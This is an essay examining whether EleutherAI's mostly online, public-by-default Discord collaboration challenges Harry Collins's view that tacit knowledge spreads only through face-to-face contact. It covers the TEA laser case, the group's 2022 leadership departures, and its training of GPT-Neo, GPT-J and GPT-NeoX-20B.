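# Online Research Collectives and Tacit Knowledge: EleutherAI and Open Interpretability Groups as a Test

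## Tacit knowledge and the claim that it needs face-to-face contact

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not put, or cannot put, into words. A baker's sense of when dough is ready is tacit, and so is much of an experienced scientist's skill at the bench. Since the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins has argued that scientists learn the tacit part of their skill from one another in person, and that journals convey only the rest. *The Face-to-Face Principle* (2022), by Collins, Evans and colleagues, extended the argument to all human communication.

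EleutherAI, a research group that formed on a chat server in July 2020, is a difficult case for that claim. Most of its members never met in person, yet they trained large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, when only a few companies had much experience doing so. If people can pass on such skill only face to face, then either the members had already learned it elsewhere or they should have failed.

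### EleutherAI and some basic terms

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. The weights start random. During a training run, the model is given a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the predictions. For a large model, this can take weeks on hundreds of specialised chips. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can then run the model. OpenAI, which built the language model GPT-3 in 2020, sold access to it but kept the weights private.

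Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started EleutherAI to build an open equivalent. They ran it on Discord, a free chat service where a community sets up a "server", a collection of text and voice channels that members can use at any hour. By 2026 the group was six years old and had become a non-profit institute working with hundreds of volunteers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Leahy, Gao and Black open the Discord server |
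| December 2020 | The group releases the Pile, 886 gigabytes of text for training language models |
| March 2021 | It releases GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion weights |
| June 2021 | It releases GPT-J, with 6 billion |
| February 2022 | It releases GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion |
| Early 2023 | The group incorporates as a non-profit and turns towards interpretability (research into what goes on inside a trained model) and alignment (getting models to do what people intend) |
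| 2025 | It releases the Common Pile, made of text whose licences permit training, and works with the UK's AI Security Institute on keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data |

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. He started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can recognise a face we know among a million, but usually cannot say how. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that this could mean that nobody can put all of the knowledge into words at once, or that nobody could ever put some of it into words.

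Collins's answer, in a 2010 book, was to sort tacit knowledge by the reason it has stayed unwritten.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not, because they want to keep it secret, because writing it down takes effort, or because they do not know that others lack it. Machine learning involves a lot of it. A paper on a new language model will often give the learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves the weights. It is less likely to list the learning rates that made earlier runs fail, or what the engineers tried when the model's error rose suddenly in the second week of training.

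Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist tipping by an angle α at speed v can stay upright by steering towards that side in a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Cyclists don't ride by this formula, but a robot with quick enough reactions might, so Collins ranks somatic knowledge as only moderately resistant to being made explicit. Machine learning involves little of it. Typing is one example, which Collins also uses, because skilled typists slow down when they think about the keys. A technician may also have a feel for when a cable has seated properly in a rack of chips, but a person can train a model on rented hardware without touching a cable.

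Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life. Collins thinks it is the hardest kind to make explicit. His examples include natural language and the ability to negotiate traffic, which differs a good deal between countries. The machine learning counterpart is a sense of which results to trust. Practitioners have opinions about which standard tests have leaked into the training data, whose reported results are reliable, and which much-praised method nobody has managed to use. These opinions change every few months, so a written list would be partly out of date by the time a newcomer read it.

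### The TEA laser

The study behind this claim concerned the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A laboratory in Quebec invented it, and in the early 1970s groups in the United States and Britain were trying to copy it. Collins started following these groups in 1970 for a master's thesis, visited six of the seven British laboratories making the attempt, and published the results in 1974. He had expected to study how information spreads. The laser suited this purpose because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke, so nobody could dispute whether it worked.

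The journals contained good instructions, but Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that people who relied on them built devices that looked like lasers and would not lase. One reason was that the lead from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode has to be short, because a long lead has too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current). A circuit diagram shows that the two parts connect but not how far apart they sit, so anyone working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up from it. People who had visited a working laser copied its complicated metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode, and did not need to know why it was built that way. Even so, one scientist who already had a working laser ran into trouble when he tried to build a second.

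Collins has described the role of personal contact in two ways, and the difference matters for an online group. In the 1985 version, which Thornton quotes, nobody built a working laser from written sources alone, and everyone who built one got something crucial from "personal contact and discussion". A few long telephone calls might meet that condition. The condition is stricter in the 2021 interview and the 2022 book: apart from the inventor, only people who had spent time in a laboratory with a working laser got theirs to work. That may accurately describe who succeeded, but it is a finding about the channels of the early 1970s. A photograph would have shown where the capacitor sat, if anyone had known it was worth photographing. In machine learning, the closest equivalent to the laboratory bench is the code and a settings file, and anyone can copy both in full without knowing which line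 matters.

Thornton questions whether making the lead short counts as knowledge if nobody at the time knew that its length mattered; the short lead was a by-product of copying. Similarly, someone can download a working training script, run it, and end up with a working model without understanding any more than before. A successful copy is therefore weak evidence that any skill has been passed on. Changing the script, breaking it, and getting it working again would be much better evidence.

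### The face-to-face principle

The principle holds that people always communicate either face to face or in some way that is "rooted in face-to-face communication". Collins and colleagues modelled it on a similar sentence of Polanyi's about tacit knowledge. By "face to face" they mean people physically in the same place, and they describe a video call as "imitation face to face". "Rooted" means that other communication depends on skills first learned face to face. On this view, two people may collaborate perfectly well by letter, but only because each first learned a language, and how to judge whom to trust, in the company of others.

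In a 2019 talk, *Why do scientists burn jet fuel when they could email*, Collins gave five reasons for going to meetings in person: scientists build trust there, pass on tacit knowledge, talk efficiently, run into people by chance and show commitment. The book's best example involves both trust and tacit knowledge. Physicists planning LIGO, the American gravitational-wave detector, wanted a mirror material that would ring for a very long time when disturbed. A Russian group had reported that sapphire did, but Western laboratories could not get their crystals to ring for nearly as long. A Russian physicist, whom the book calls Checkov, came to Glasgow to show the team how to make the measurement. One team member remembered spending 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, but they did not reach the Russian figure. Checkov left behind a crystal that he vouched for, but later told them that it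 must be flawed.

To most people this would look like fraud. The Glasgow team carried on anyway and eventually got the measurement. They told Collins that they had come to trust Checkov completely from watching him work, and that it helped that he preferred a quick sandwich to a restaurant. Collins and colleagues conclude that without this trust the team would almost certainly have given up. They concede that this claim is counterfactual, and it also rests on a single case. The mechanism is still plausible, because some skills take so many failed attempts that a learner needs a reason to believe the thing can be done. The Glasgow team got that reason from Checkov in person, while people trying to build a model like GPT-3 in 2020 got it from the fact that GPT-3 existed.

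Presence also makes it easier to disagree. Gravitational-wave physicists whom Collins interviewed at a meeting in Budapest in 2015 described small groups in which they could tell a trusted colleague "that's wrong" and get a new idea out of the argument. With distant collaborators, they said, suspicions built up until they met and had a beer. Talking is also faster than email. Collins and his coauthors recorded the first 107 minutes of their own two-day project meeting and counted 525 substantive turns, each with a change of speaker. They estimated that the whole meeting would have taken seven people about a year by email. But email is slow compared with other online media. The book itself classes instant messaging with the telephone and video, because people can reply at once and interrupt, and a busy Discord channel belongs in that class too.

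The argument also concerns socialisation, the process by which a newcomer becomes a member. Collins and colleagues believe that much of what scientific journals print is wrong or unreliable, and that specialists know which part to ignore because of what they hear, and do not hear, over lunch. When Collins went to fewer conferences late in his fieldwork, his grasp of the physics held up far better than his grasp of which new people to take seriously. The groups that settle such questions, which Collins and colleagues call core sets, keep tight boundaries. The physicists came to trust Collins deeply only after he had spent a few years attending nearly every meeting, eating with them and keeping their secrets. A server that anybody can join has hardly any such boundary, so if Collins and colleagues are right, it should be a poor place to learn whom to believe.

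Collins's own career gives some idea of how much contact full fluency takes. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) write that he began his immersion among gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s, and that by the end of the decade he was having technical conversations like those physicists have with each other. A stricter test is the imitation game, in which a judge questions a specialist and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. They date Collins's attempt to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist to 2005, about ten years after he began. This is probably far more than the minimum, because Collins was a sociologist working outside his own field and was not trying to find out how little contact would be enough.

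The same paper contains an idea that supports the other side. Collins and Evans hold that a person can come to understand a practice through its language alone, without ever taking part in it, which they call interactional expertise. They conjecture that such a person could match a practitioner in any test of talk. If talk is enough, it is not obvious why typed talk should fall short. The 2022 account answers that fluency comes from live conversation, with its gestures and pauses, which a transcript loses. It admits that this cannot be proved, and imagines that someone might one day test it by comparing vast collections of spoken and written language. It also doubts that a machine could become as fluent as a person without being part of human society. Language models have since become fluent largely by training on text. This suggests that text carries more of a community's unwritten knowledge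 than the 2022 account assumed, though it does not show that a newcomer to a science can learn whom to trust from a chat log.

### What the principle allows

Collins and colleagues argue that a society needs face-to-face contact to produce sound knowledge, but they do not claim that every discovery needs a meeting. They call their argument "theoretical" because a society could neglect such contact for a long time before the damage showed. No single online success can therefore refute it.

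They even offer a counter-example, though they set it aside because the friendship involved did not change any culture in a deep way. Collins and the psychologist Arthur Reber published a joint paper in 2013, written after about 600 emails in three months and without having met. Reber used "tacit" to mean unconscious, while Collins used it to mean unspoken. Reber several times explained a theory of expertise that Collins already knew thoroughly, and the exchange nearly collapsed once or twice. Still, each man adopted something of the other's way of seeing. When they finally spoke on Skype, after some five years and 1,000 emails, Collins felt able to make a criticism that he had not dared to put in writing. The reason for setting the case aside is fair, but unwritten assumptions did cross between disciplines by text alone, slowly and with a good deal of irritation.

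A more useful limit concerns trust. The authors distinguish transactional trust, which remote systems handle well because everyone can soon see whether the other side delivered, from moral trust, which people need when nobody will know for years. They apply the same distinction to science. Anyone can see whether a TEA laser works, because a working one burns things. With the early gravitational-wave detectors, physicists disagreed about what a working detector ought to detect, and the last traces of that dispute took nearly 50 years to fade. Training a language model is more like building the laser, because researchers can see whether the error falls and other people can run the result. Interpretability is often more like the detectors, since researchers may disagree about what a correct explanation of a model would look like. If the authors are right, an online group should find it easier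 to learn to build models than to learn which claims to believe about how models work internally. But visible success isn't always enough, since people could not build the laser from the journals even though everyone could see whether it worked.

The book describes software as an especially hard case for its own view. About 1,500 developers contribute to each two-month cycle of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and they do almost all of it through public mailing lists and logs. They can share code without loss, and others can test it at once. John McLevey, who co-wrote the book, observed conferences of Linux and other open-source developers between 2016 and 2019 and found that face-to-face meetings still mattered. Senior developers hold a small invitation-only summit for problems that are easier to settle in person, and conferences build goodwill that the notoriously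 hostile mailing list does not. New contributors mostly came to those conferences already skilled, having learned to program in classrooms, start-ups and large companies, so the kernel community did not need to teach them.

This is good evidence that people who could stay at home still choose to meet, but weaker evidence that they have to. Collins and colleagues grant that someone who had gained enough expertise elsewhere could get code into the kernel without attending any meetings, and nobody has observed what would happen to Linux if the meetings stopped.

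In an appendix, Collins and colleagues address the contrary view from business, which rests on research into virtual teams, whose members communicate only remotely. A 2014 review of this research by Purvanova found that virtual teams did worse than local ones in experiments with students, but that field studies included some extraordinarily effective ones. The most striking was a group from Boeing and partner firms that designed a new rocket engine cheaply and unusually fast while communicating remotely, often by teleconference. Collins and colleagues reply that the researchers who studied this group did not check closely whether the participants had met before. They add that the engineers may each have supplied a separate piece without needing to understand the whole, and that their common education in engineering would have given them all a shared language before the project began.

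The last part of that reply is hard to refute, since nearly every adult specialist was once in a classroom. But the authors do describe what would challenge their thesis. They place collaborations on three scales: how deeply the parties take part in each other's work, how much tacit knowledge they gain from each other, and how much of their contact is in person. They expect the three to rise together, so the challenge would come from a group that scored high on the first two while staying remote.

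### Turner's objection

Some critics doubt that collective tacit knowledge exists. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber) summarises Collins's view that this knowledge is located in society, whose members' brains connect somewhat like neurons in a single brain, and that individuals live off it like parasites. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, thinks this confuses "collective" with "social", since the evidence shows people interacting and adjusting to one another but doesn't show a further thing that the group possesses. Turner traces the mistake to neo-Kantian philosophy, which popularised the idea that members of a group must share presuppositions and confused what logic requires with what is true of actual groups. Turner argues that individuals and their interactions explain everything the collective version was supposed to explain.

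Collins published *Refining the tacit* (2013) in the same journal issue and kept the category in the 2022 book. The best support for it in his later work is the observation that people lose fluency when they lose touch with the group. Turner can accept this, since someone who stops interacting also stops adjusting. Both would broadly expect newcomers to an online group to need a great deal of contact with people who already have the knowledge. If Turner is right, people who leave take the knowledge with them, except for any habits others have already picked up from them, whereas Collins would expect a community of reasonable size to keep it.

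### What would count as evidence

Applied to a particular EleutherAI project, the dispute comes down to five questions:

1. What know-how did the project need that the published papers lacked?
2. Who already had it?
3. By what channel did it pass to others: chat, code, a call, a meeting?
4. What result shows that those others had acquired it, and had not merely copied a file?
5. What stayed with particular individuals?

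The second question is the harder one. Many of EleutherAI's members had studied at universities or worked at technology firms, where they learned to program, to read a paper and to be suspicious of a result that looks too good. They will have learned much of this from people in the same room. As with Linux, an online project may look as if it depended only on chat messages when it actually relied on skills its members had learned face to face years before.

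Everyone on the Discord server learned to speak from people who were physically present, and no record of the server can remove this confounder. If, as the strongest form of the principle holds, that early contact is enough to make all their later communication "rooted" in face-to-face contact, then nothing EleutherAI or any other group did could count for or against that form of the principle.

A narrower claim can be tested, which is that a person can acquire the unwritten skill of a specialty only by spending time in the same place as someone who has it. The later accounts of the TEA laser make this claim, and it is the version that matters in practice to anyone deciding whether to open an office or a chat server. EleutherAI is a better test of it than Linux because the specialty was so new. In 2020 hardly anyone had trained a model on the scale of GPT-3, and most of those who had were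 at a few companies, so members could not have learned to do it in their degrees. General skill in programming and statistics might still explain much of any success. The strongest evidence would come from members who arrived with little training of any kind, and from skills that nobody on the server had when it opened.

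## How EleutherAI works in public channels, and what happened when its leaders left in 2022

EleutherAI grew out of a conversation on another Discord server, where machine learning enthusiasts were passing the time during the 2020 pandemic. Connor Leahy suggested it would be fun to build a model like GPT-3, and somebody replied that they should do it in earnest. Leahy told this story in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a 2022 podcast interview. Leahy estimated that only a few dozen people in the world knew how to build such models when the group started, all of them at large companies. Leahy compared much of machine learning to alchemy because making things work required knowing secret tricks.

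Few people who joined can have known those tricks. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a short workshop paper on the group's methods, describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields outside machine learning. They could program, but had to learn the specialised part of the skill after they arrived.

### Working in public

Anyone can join the server, and EleutherAI has no formal membership beyond that. People belong if they take part and say they do. Administrators and moderators have a few private channels, but everyone can read the rest on joining, including the project channels. The group calls this "public by default". It has only a few channels for general discussion, so unrelated conversations overlap, but Phang and colleagues think this also makes members more aware of one another's work. They compare the server to a laboratory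 where anyone can wander the halls and listen. In 2022 they knew of no other major research group that did most of its work in public view; BigScience and LAION, two other open collaborations, kept more of theirs private.

Members coordinated their projects almost entirely in text, though they also held a few regular voice sessions, such as reading groups and a casual weekly chat. Using text meant that two members on opposite sides of the world could work on a problem without being awake at the same time, and a newcomer could search the conversation afterwards.

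Projects start with individual members, who read a new paper or notice an open question in an existing project and usually run the first experiments alone. If other people get interested, the member recruits volunteers. Once they have worked out what the project involves, they can ask for time on the group's shared chips and may get their own channel. Other members read that channel like a newsletter and sometimes help with a problem. Phang and colleagues believe that people discussed ideas more seriously because they knew somebody might soon try them.

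### How a chat channel could carry unwritten skill

Much of what a newcomer needs is relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but have not. A chat channel weakens some of the reasons for leaving it unwritten. Writing up a failed experiment for publication takes a long time and earns little credit, while mentioning it in a channel takes a few seconds. Phang and colleagues add that the tone of Discord, which people know mainly as a place to talk about games, helped researchers feel comfortable sharing half-supported guesses, details of their code and negative results.

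Another reason is that experts don't know what beginners lack. Someone writing a paper has to guess, but a reader who is stuck can ask, and the expert learns from the question what the paper left out. This only works if people who know the answer see the question. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 language model projects, including one from EleutherAI. That developer said experts regularly joined conversations on the server and answered questions, including some who worked for companies that do not publish their models. These employees presumably can't reveal everything, so the channel helps less with knowledge that companies keep secret than with knowledge that goes unshared because writing it up takes effort. But an employee who can't share the company's code may still be free to tell a stranger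 that an approach doesn't work.

Newcomers can also watch things go wrong. While the group was training GPT-NeoX-20B, its largest model, it kept the run's live charts public. The run crashed more than once because the team forgot to move saved checkpoints off a disk that was too small to hold them all. Papers rarely mention such mistakes, but someone who has watched this one happen will probably check the disk first.

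The searchable record has limits that Phang and colleagues do not discuss. A search helps people who already know what their problem is called. It also finds only what somebody typed. A programmer who tries six fixes may report only the one that worked, whereas someone watching the programmer work would have seen the other five.

It is less clear how well the channels teach newcomers whom to believe. Collins and colleagues would expect an open server to do this badly. Phang and colleagues trust the open-source maxim that enough readers will find any bug. The maxim is reasonable for code, which any reader can run, but weaker for judgements such as whether a research question is worth six months of work, because a hundred readers may all make the same mistake. Still, newcomers to a public channel see who objects to a claim and how the argument ends, while a journal would normally show them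 only the claim.

The most striking evidence that people learned is anecdotal. Phang and colleagues report that people with little background in computer science and no research experience became core contributors or led projects within weeks, but they do not name these people, describe what they could do by the end, or say how many others tried and gave up. All five authors belonged to EleutherAI and wrote the paper to persuade other groups to work the same way.

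In a retrospective from early 2023, EleutherAI quoted Hailey Schoelkopf, who did much of the work on a later set of models. Schoelkopf said that people had willingly shared knowledge, and reported learning "a ton" from months on the server. The retrospective also describes how Wes Brown brought in knowledge from outside. Brown had years of experience with high-performance computing and networks before helping with the machines for GPT-NeoX-20B, and got a new career in machine learning infrastructure in return. EleutherAI collected these accounts for its own blog, so they will lean towards satisfied members.

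Linåker and colleagues offer a partial outside check, though they also relied on what the EleutherAI developer told them. Anyone could read the code for GPT-NeoX, the group's library for training large models, and ask questions about it, but outsiders rarely contributed code because few had the expertise. Those who did were using the library professionally, in universities or industry. Another project in the study, which trains Polish models, also left training mostly to its internal team and doubted that Poland had many more experts at that level. The researchers say the knowledge needed to develop models is often tacit.

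### The costs that members admit

Phang and colleagues list three drawbacks. The first is that volunteers who are excited about a project at the start do less over time, deliver late or fail to deliver, and nobody has much power over them. Phang and colleagues thought that EleutherAI had been lucky in its motivated members and famous projects, and that it would eventually need a way to reward good work.

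Scooping is another drawback of working in public. Anyone can take an idea from a public channel and publish it without credit, and a company with more chips can finish the experiments sooner. Members sometimes responded by citing their own tweets or posting findings on the group's blog, but this was not always enough. They decided that the benefits of working in public outweighed the risk. Scooping would also be evidence that people can learn research ideas from text, since the scooper must have understood enough from reading to use them. But the people best placed to scoop others already have most of the skill, and Phang and colleagues do not report how many cases there were.

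Finally, some things should not be public. EleutherAI carefully considered whether to release each major model, but it could not review every chat message that way and relied on members to act responsibly. Leahy later described this as a difficulty. In an open community, someone who comes across a dangerous idea has little time to decide whether to share it, because the discussion is already public. Leahy's next organisation took the opposite approach.

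### The departures of 2022

EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. In its retrospective, it called April to July an "identity crisis", during which members sometimes wondered whether the group was finished.

| Who left | Where they went | What happened on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of the three founders | Conjecture, a new alignment company in London | Black had led the technical work towards larger models and now had much less time for it |
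| Leo Gao, the third founder, and Ben Wang, who had built GPT-J with Aran Komatsuzaki | OpenAI | Gao kept taking part in alignment discussions |
| Most people with experience of text-to-image models | Stability AI | Image research gradually moved elsewhere, though a few people still collaborated |

Louis Castricato also set up CarperAI, a laboratory for training models from human feedback, and Tanishq Abraham started MedARC, which works on medical uses of AI.

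More of EleutherAI's leaders left for Conjecture than for any other organization. Leahy and Black founded it with Gabriel Alfour, and its investors included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In its announcement of 8 April, Conjecture (2022) described its founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni. They planned to train and study advanced models, using their hands-on experience from EleutherAI, and to fund the company by selling products. The company started with three founders and five employees in a cramped shared office, and had 18 full-time staff by early 2023.

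Conjecture would also keep its research private unless an internal review approved publication. Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the founders posted the same announcement under the title *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, asked why people from such an open group had chosen this. Leahy answered that information cannot be taken back once it is out, so it is safer to share it only deliberately. Some of the people who had learned in public would now keep the know-how they gained next inside a company, and presumably so would those at OpenAI.

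In the same discussion, Leahy wrote that EleutherAI had many projects underway and did not seem to be slowing down. The retrospective contradicts this. According to EleutherAI, its members kept doing research during those months, but very little of it was EleutherAI's own. The main exception was a paper about an image-generation method that members had invented a year earlier. The decline was also self-reinforcing, because people wanted to be where the activity was and joined projects elsewhere, which left less activity on the server.

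EleutherAI gave two reasons for the departures. The first was that volunteers will not do boring work they don't want to do, and building a large model involves plenty of it, such as fixing bugs and cleaning data. Leahy wanted a more structured organisation for this reason. The second was pay, since EleutherAI was in effect teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free.

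Neither reason concerns the limits of text. People who had worked together online did set up an office in London, but they complained about volunteers who skipped dull tasks, and nobody said that chat had failed to teach them anything. If anything, the departures are better evidence of learning than the testimonials. OpenAI hired two of the members who had built EleutherAI's models, Stability AI hired most of EleutherAI's image specialists, and investors funded the founders. All of them had reason to check that the skill was real. They may have been paying partly for talent or training that these people had before they joined EleutherAI, but that training is very unlikely to have included models of this size.

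### Biderman's remedy

Stella Biderman, who stayed, also concluded that EleutherAI was too chaotic to keep its people. Biderman had offers from companies that build language models but did not think it right to stop working on open-source AI, and spent the summer of 2022 planning how to turn the group into a non-profit institute.

Biderman thought the problem was that people no longer did work organised on the server. This mattered even to those who took no part in the work, because many had come to talk to people doing advanced research, and without that research the server was like any other place to chat about AI.

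To restart research where everyone could see it, Biderman opened a channel for Pythia, a set of models for studying how training changes a model, and persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run projects in channels of their own. Biderman also helped current and former contributors find funding so that they could treat EleutherAI as a part-time job. Stability AI, which had hired many of the image researchers, provided much of the support. By early 2023, nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers, and the original channel had become so crowded that the group had to open a new section of the server.

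Part-time pay was a temporary measure. When EleutherAI announced its non-profit institute in 2023, it wrote that most contributors could not keep up advanced research on top of a forty-hour working week. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full time. Biderman ran the institute with Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit, and Leahy, who had formally stepped down as a leader along with Black, joined the board. Biderman told The NonProfit Times that full-time employees would allow longer projects than volunteers could manage. EleutherAI still kept its server open to everyone. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists among the backers Stability AI, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, the design company Canva, and CoreWeave and Lambda, two firms that rent out chips.

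### Did the know-how disappear?

The code, models and chat logs stayed online while many of the people who had produced them left, and research on the server nearly stopped. This looks like a natural experiment, but it doesn't show that an archive cannot keep know-how alive without active practitioners. The same thing would have happened if everyone still knew exactly what to do but had found better-paid or more interesting work.

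There were several reasons for money and attention to move elsewhere. Leahy considered computing power, rather than engineering or data, the biggest bottleneck in building large models, and chat logs do not provide it. The group's original purpose was also fading, because researchers no longer needed EleutherAI to train such models for them. In February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model that anyone could freely download, but by the end of the year it was tied for sixth and the largest was the size of GPT-3. A hobby that began among people stuck at home in 2020 also probably had more competition for their time by 2022.

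The way work restarted offers some evidence for choosing between the explanations. If the know-how had decayed, the group should have had to relearn it, repeating old mistakes, whereas if only money and attention had moved, work should have resumed soon after they returned. The second explanation fits better for language models. EleutherAI released the Pythia models, the largest with about 13 billion weights, on 16 December 2022, a few months after the lull. Biderman had been working on Pythia for close to a year by early 2023, so the project probably began before the lull ended.

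Some experienced people stayed, so that speed does not show that the archive had preserved the skill. Seventeen people wrote the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. At least four of them left for Conjecture or OpenAI, but two others, Biderman and Purohit, worked on Pythia. The other new projects also had experienced leaders, since Komatsuzaki had helped build GPT-J and Crowson had developed some of the group's best-known image methods. EleutherAI describes no case of newcomers reviving an abandoned line of work from the logs alone. The closest case is the tuned lens, a tool for reading a model's intermediate predictions, which stalled when its developers got busy and resumed when Nora Belrose took it over. But Belrose could ask Biderman, who was one of those developers.

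Research areas that lost more people did worse. EleutherAI admitted that, with so many alignment researchers at Conjecture and OpenAI, it was not in a good position to do alignment research outside interpretability, although its reading groups and discussions continued. This is the best support for the idea that know-how leaves with people. But it is hard to tell whether EleutherAI lacked the skills or just enough people, and the work started to pick up again within months.

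An archive may get little attention. When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, it offered the model's partly trained checkpoints to anyone who asked, but about a year later it had received no serious requests. Two papers cited the Pythia models within a week. The comparison isn't clean, because Pythia was easier to get and its designers had built it for research on such checkpoints. But the difference fits Biderman's view that people gather around active research.

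On balance, the lull is good evidence that an archive does not attract people or organise their work, but it tells us little about whether people can learn from one. In a proper test, people who had never worked with the original team would get money, chips and time, and would try to train a new model and fix it when it broke, using only the code and the logs. The 2022 departures fell far short of this, because the lull lasted about four months, several of the experts stayed, and some of those who had left were still answering questions on the server.

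The departures also bear on the dispute between Collins and Turner over whether a community holds knowledge of its own. Several people experienced in model training stayed, and that work recovered quickly. Most of the experienced image researchers left together, and image research moved with them to Stability AI. Turner would expect this if know-how resides in individuals. Collins could reply that too few image researchers remained to count as a community, and the numbers are too small to rule that out.

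### The group in 2026

By 2026, EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff, a smaller core than its twenty full-time researchers in 2023. They work with about a dozen regular volunteers and with collaborators elsewhere. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports that more than 200 people are active on the server each month, in a community that spans over 30 countries. Staff still discuss and coordinate their work mainly on the public server, where there is little distinction between employees and volunteers.

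Decisions are less open than discussion. The developer whom Linåker and colleagues interviewed said the core team makes the final decisions on GPT-NeoX and on the Evaluation Harness, the group's library for testing models, because dozens of users rely on the first and thousands on the second. A careless change could break their work. Volunteers can organise their own projects in other channels, and the staff may ask someone who suggests a good project to lead it if no staff member has time.

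The group has also become more cautious about how much people can learn by watching. It asks those who want to learn about AI research to mainly observe, so that discussion stays at the level of researchers. But it now says that public models, data and code "are not enough", and that researchers also need computing power, mentors and the chance to lead. It has distributed more than a million dollars to community projects and runs a yearly online programme for people with little research experience.

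Some newcomers still arrive much as they did in the early days. Mohammad Aflah Khan told EleutherAI about seeing a tweet about Pythia, finding researchers whose papers Khan already knew "hanging out" on the server, and joining some of their projects. Khan now works there. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper lists seventeen authors, and only two of them, Biderman and Quentin Anthony, are among the 13 people on EleutherAI's *Staff* page for 2026. The institute has therefore kept building and maintaining training software even though almost all of its people have changed. Some of the newer staff may have learned the work elsewhere, but when they joined, they could still ask at least two of the original builders.

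## Training language models from GPT-Neo to GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI had no training code when it started in July 2020. By February 2022 its members had built GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, and had written new software for each. The three models are a better test of skill than a single successful replication, because nobody could have produced GPT-NeoX-20B by rerunning the code for GPT-Neo.

### What OpenAI's paper left out

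In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave each model's size, batch size and learning rate. It described the training text only in outline, as scraped web pages, books and Wikipedia, and did not release it. Anyone who wanted to build an equivalent had to find hundreds of gigabytes of text elsewhere.

They also needed code that could spread one model over many chips. At two bytes each, twenty billion weights take up 40 gigabytes, the full memory of each chip that EleutherAI later used. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, needs several times as much again. Engineers can split each layer of the network across chips (tensor parallelism), give each chip a few consecutive layers (pipeline parallelism), or run copies of the model on different text and combine their adjustments (data parallelism). Large runs often use all three. Each method requires the chips to exchange data, and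 if the work is poorly arranged, they spend much of their time waiting for that data.

Someone then has to get the network between the servers to run at full speed and watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The loss should fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly. If it doesn't, the cause may be an odd stretch of text, a learning rate that is too high, or a bug, and a wrong guess can waste weeks. Papers usually show the loss curve of the run that worked, so readers get little practice in recognising the curves of failed runs.

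Having a model's weights and code is not always enough to run it. Facebook had released both for Megatron-11B, an 11-billion-weight model. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wanted to compare it with their own model in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, but the code did not work and they never got Megatron-11B running. According to the GPT-J page on Hugging Face, several people had written their own code for the weights but could not match the expected quality. Though no longer beginners, they were all in much the same position as the physicists who tried and failed to build lasers from journal articles alone.

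### Mesh TensorFlow and the Pile

Leahy had worked on GPT-2, OpenAI's previous language model, and still had access to many TPUs, Google's machine learning chips, through a programme that lends them to researchers. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that members had not expected to get very far with them. The TPUs required TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and models of this size also required an obscure extension called Mesh TensorFlow.

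The documentation was poor, so members worked out the library's behaviour by trial and error and complained about it in chat. Sid Black found that two functions with nearly the same name did different things. Another member reported that GPT-Neo kept crashing with a memory error, and later that moving one line to the top of the file stopped the crash, which happened only with one installation of Python. A fix like this would not appear in a paper, but posting it took a minute and could save the next person an evening.

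Members disliked the quality of Common Crawl, a huge public scrape of the web, so they built their own training dataset, the Pile, from 22 sources. These included scientific papers, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles, Ubuntu users' chat logs and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Members repeated some of the better sources to give them more weight. The work took months, but much of it was ordinary programming, which made it a good starting point for newcomers. Laurence Golding, a web developer, found the server through a Reddit post and spent the next month collecting and cleaning data. Golding later helped test GPT-NeoX-20B and run experiments on its design.

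Professionals soon used the Pile. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, told Black and colleagues privately that it had trained its large model, Jurassic-1, on the dataset.

### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

Members trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, which they saw as practice for something much larger. They were more interested in the many problems with their code than in the models, which they left on their hard drives for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. The attention the release got surprised them.

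While they waited for other hardware, Ben Wang wrote a new training program for the TPUs using JAX, a newer Google library with fewer pitfalls. According to an account of the GPT-J release on cur.at, the new program processed 151,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second with a 6-billion-weight model, while the old one had processed 148,000 on the same set of TPUs with a model less than half the size. At the new program's speed, training GPT-J on 402 billion tokens would take about a month.

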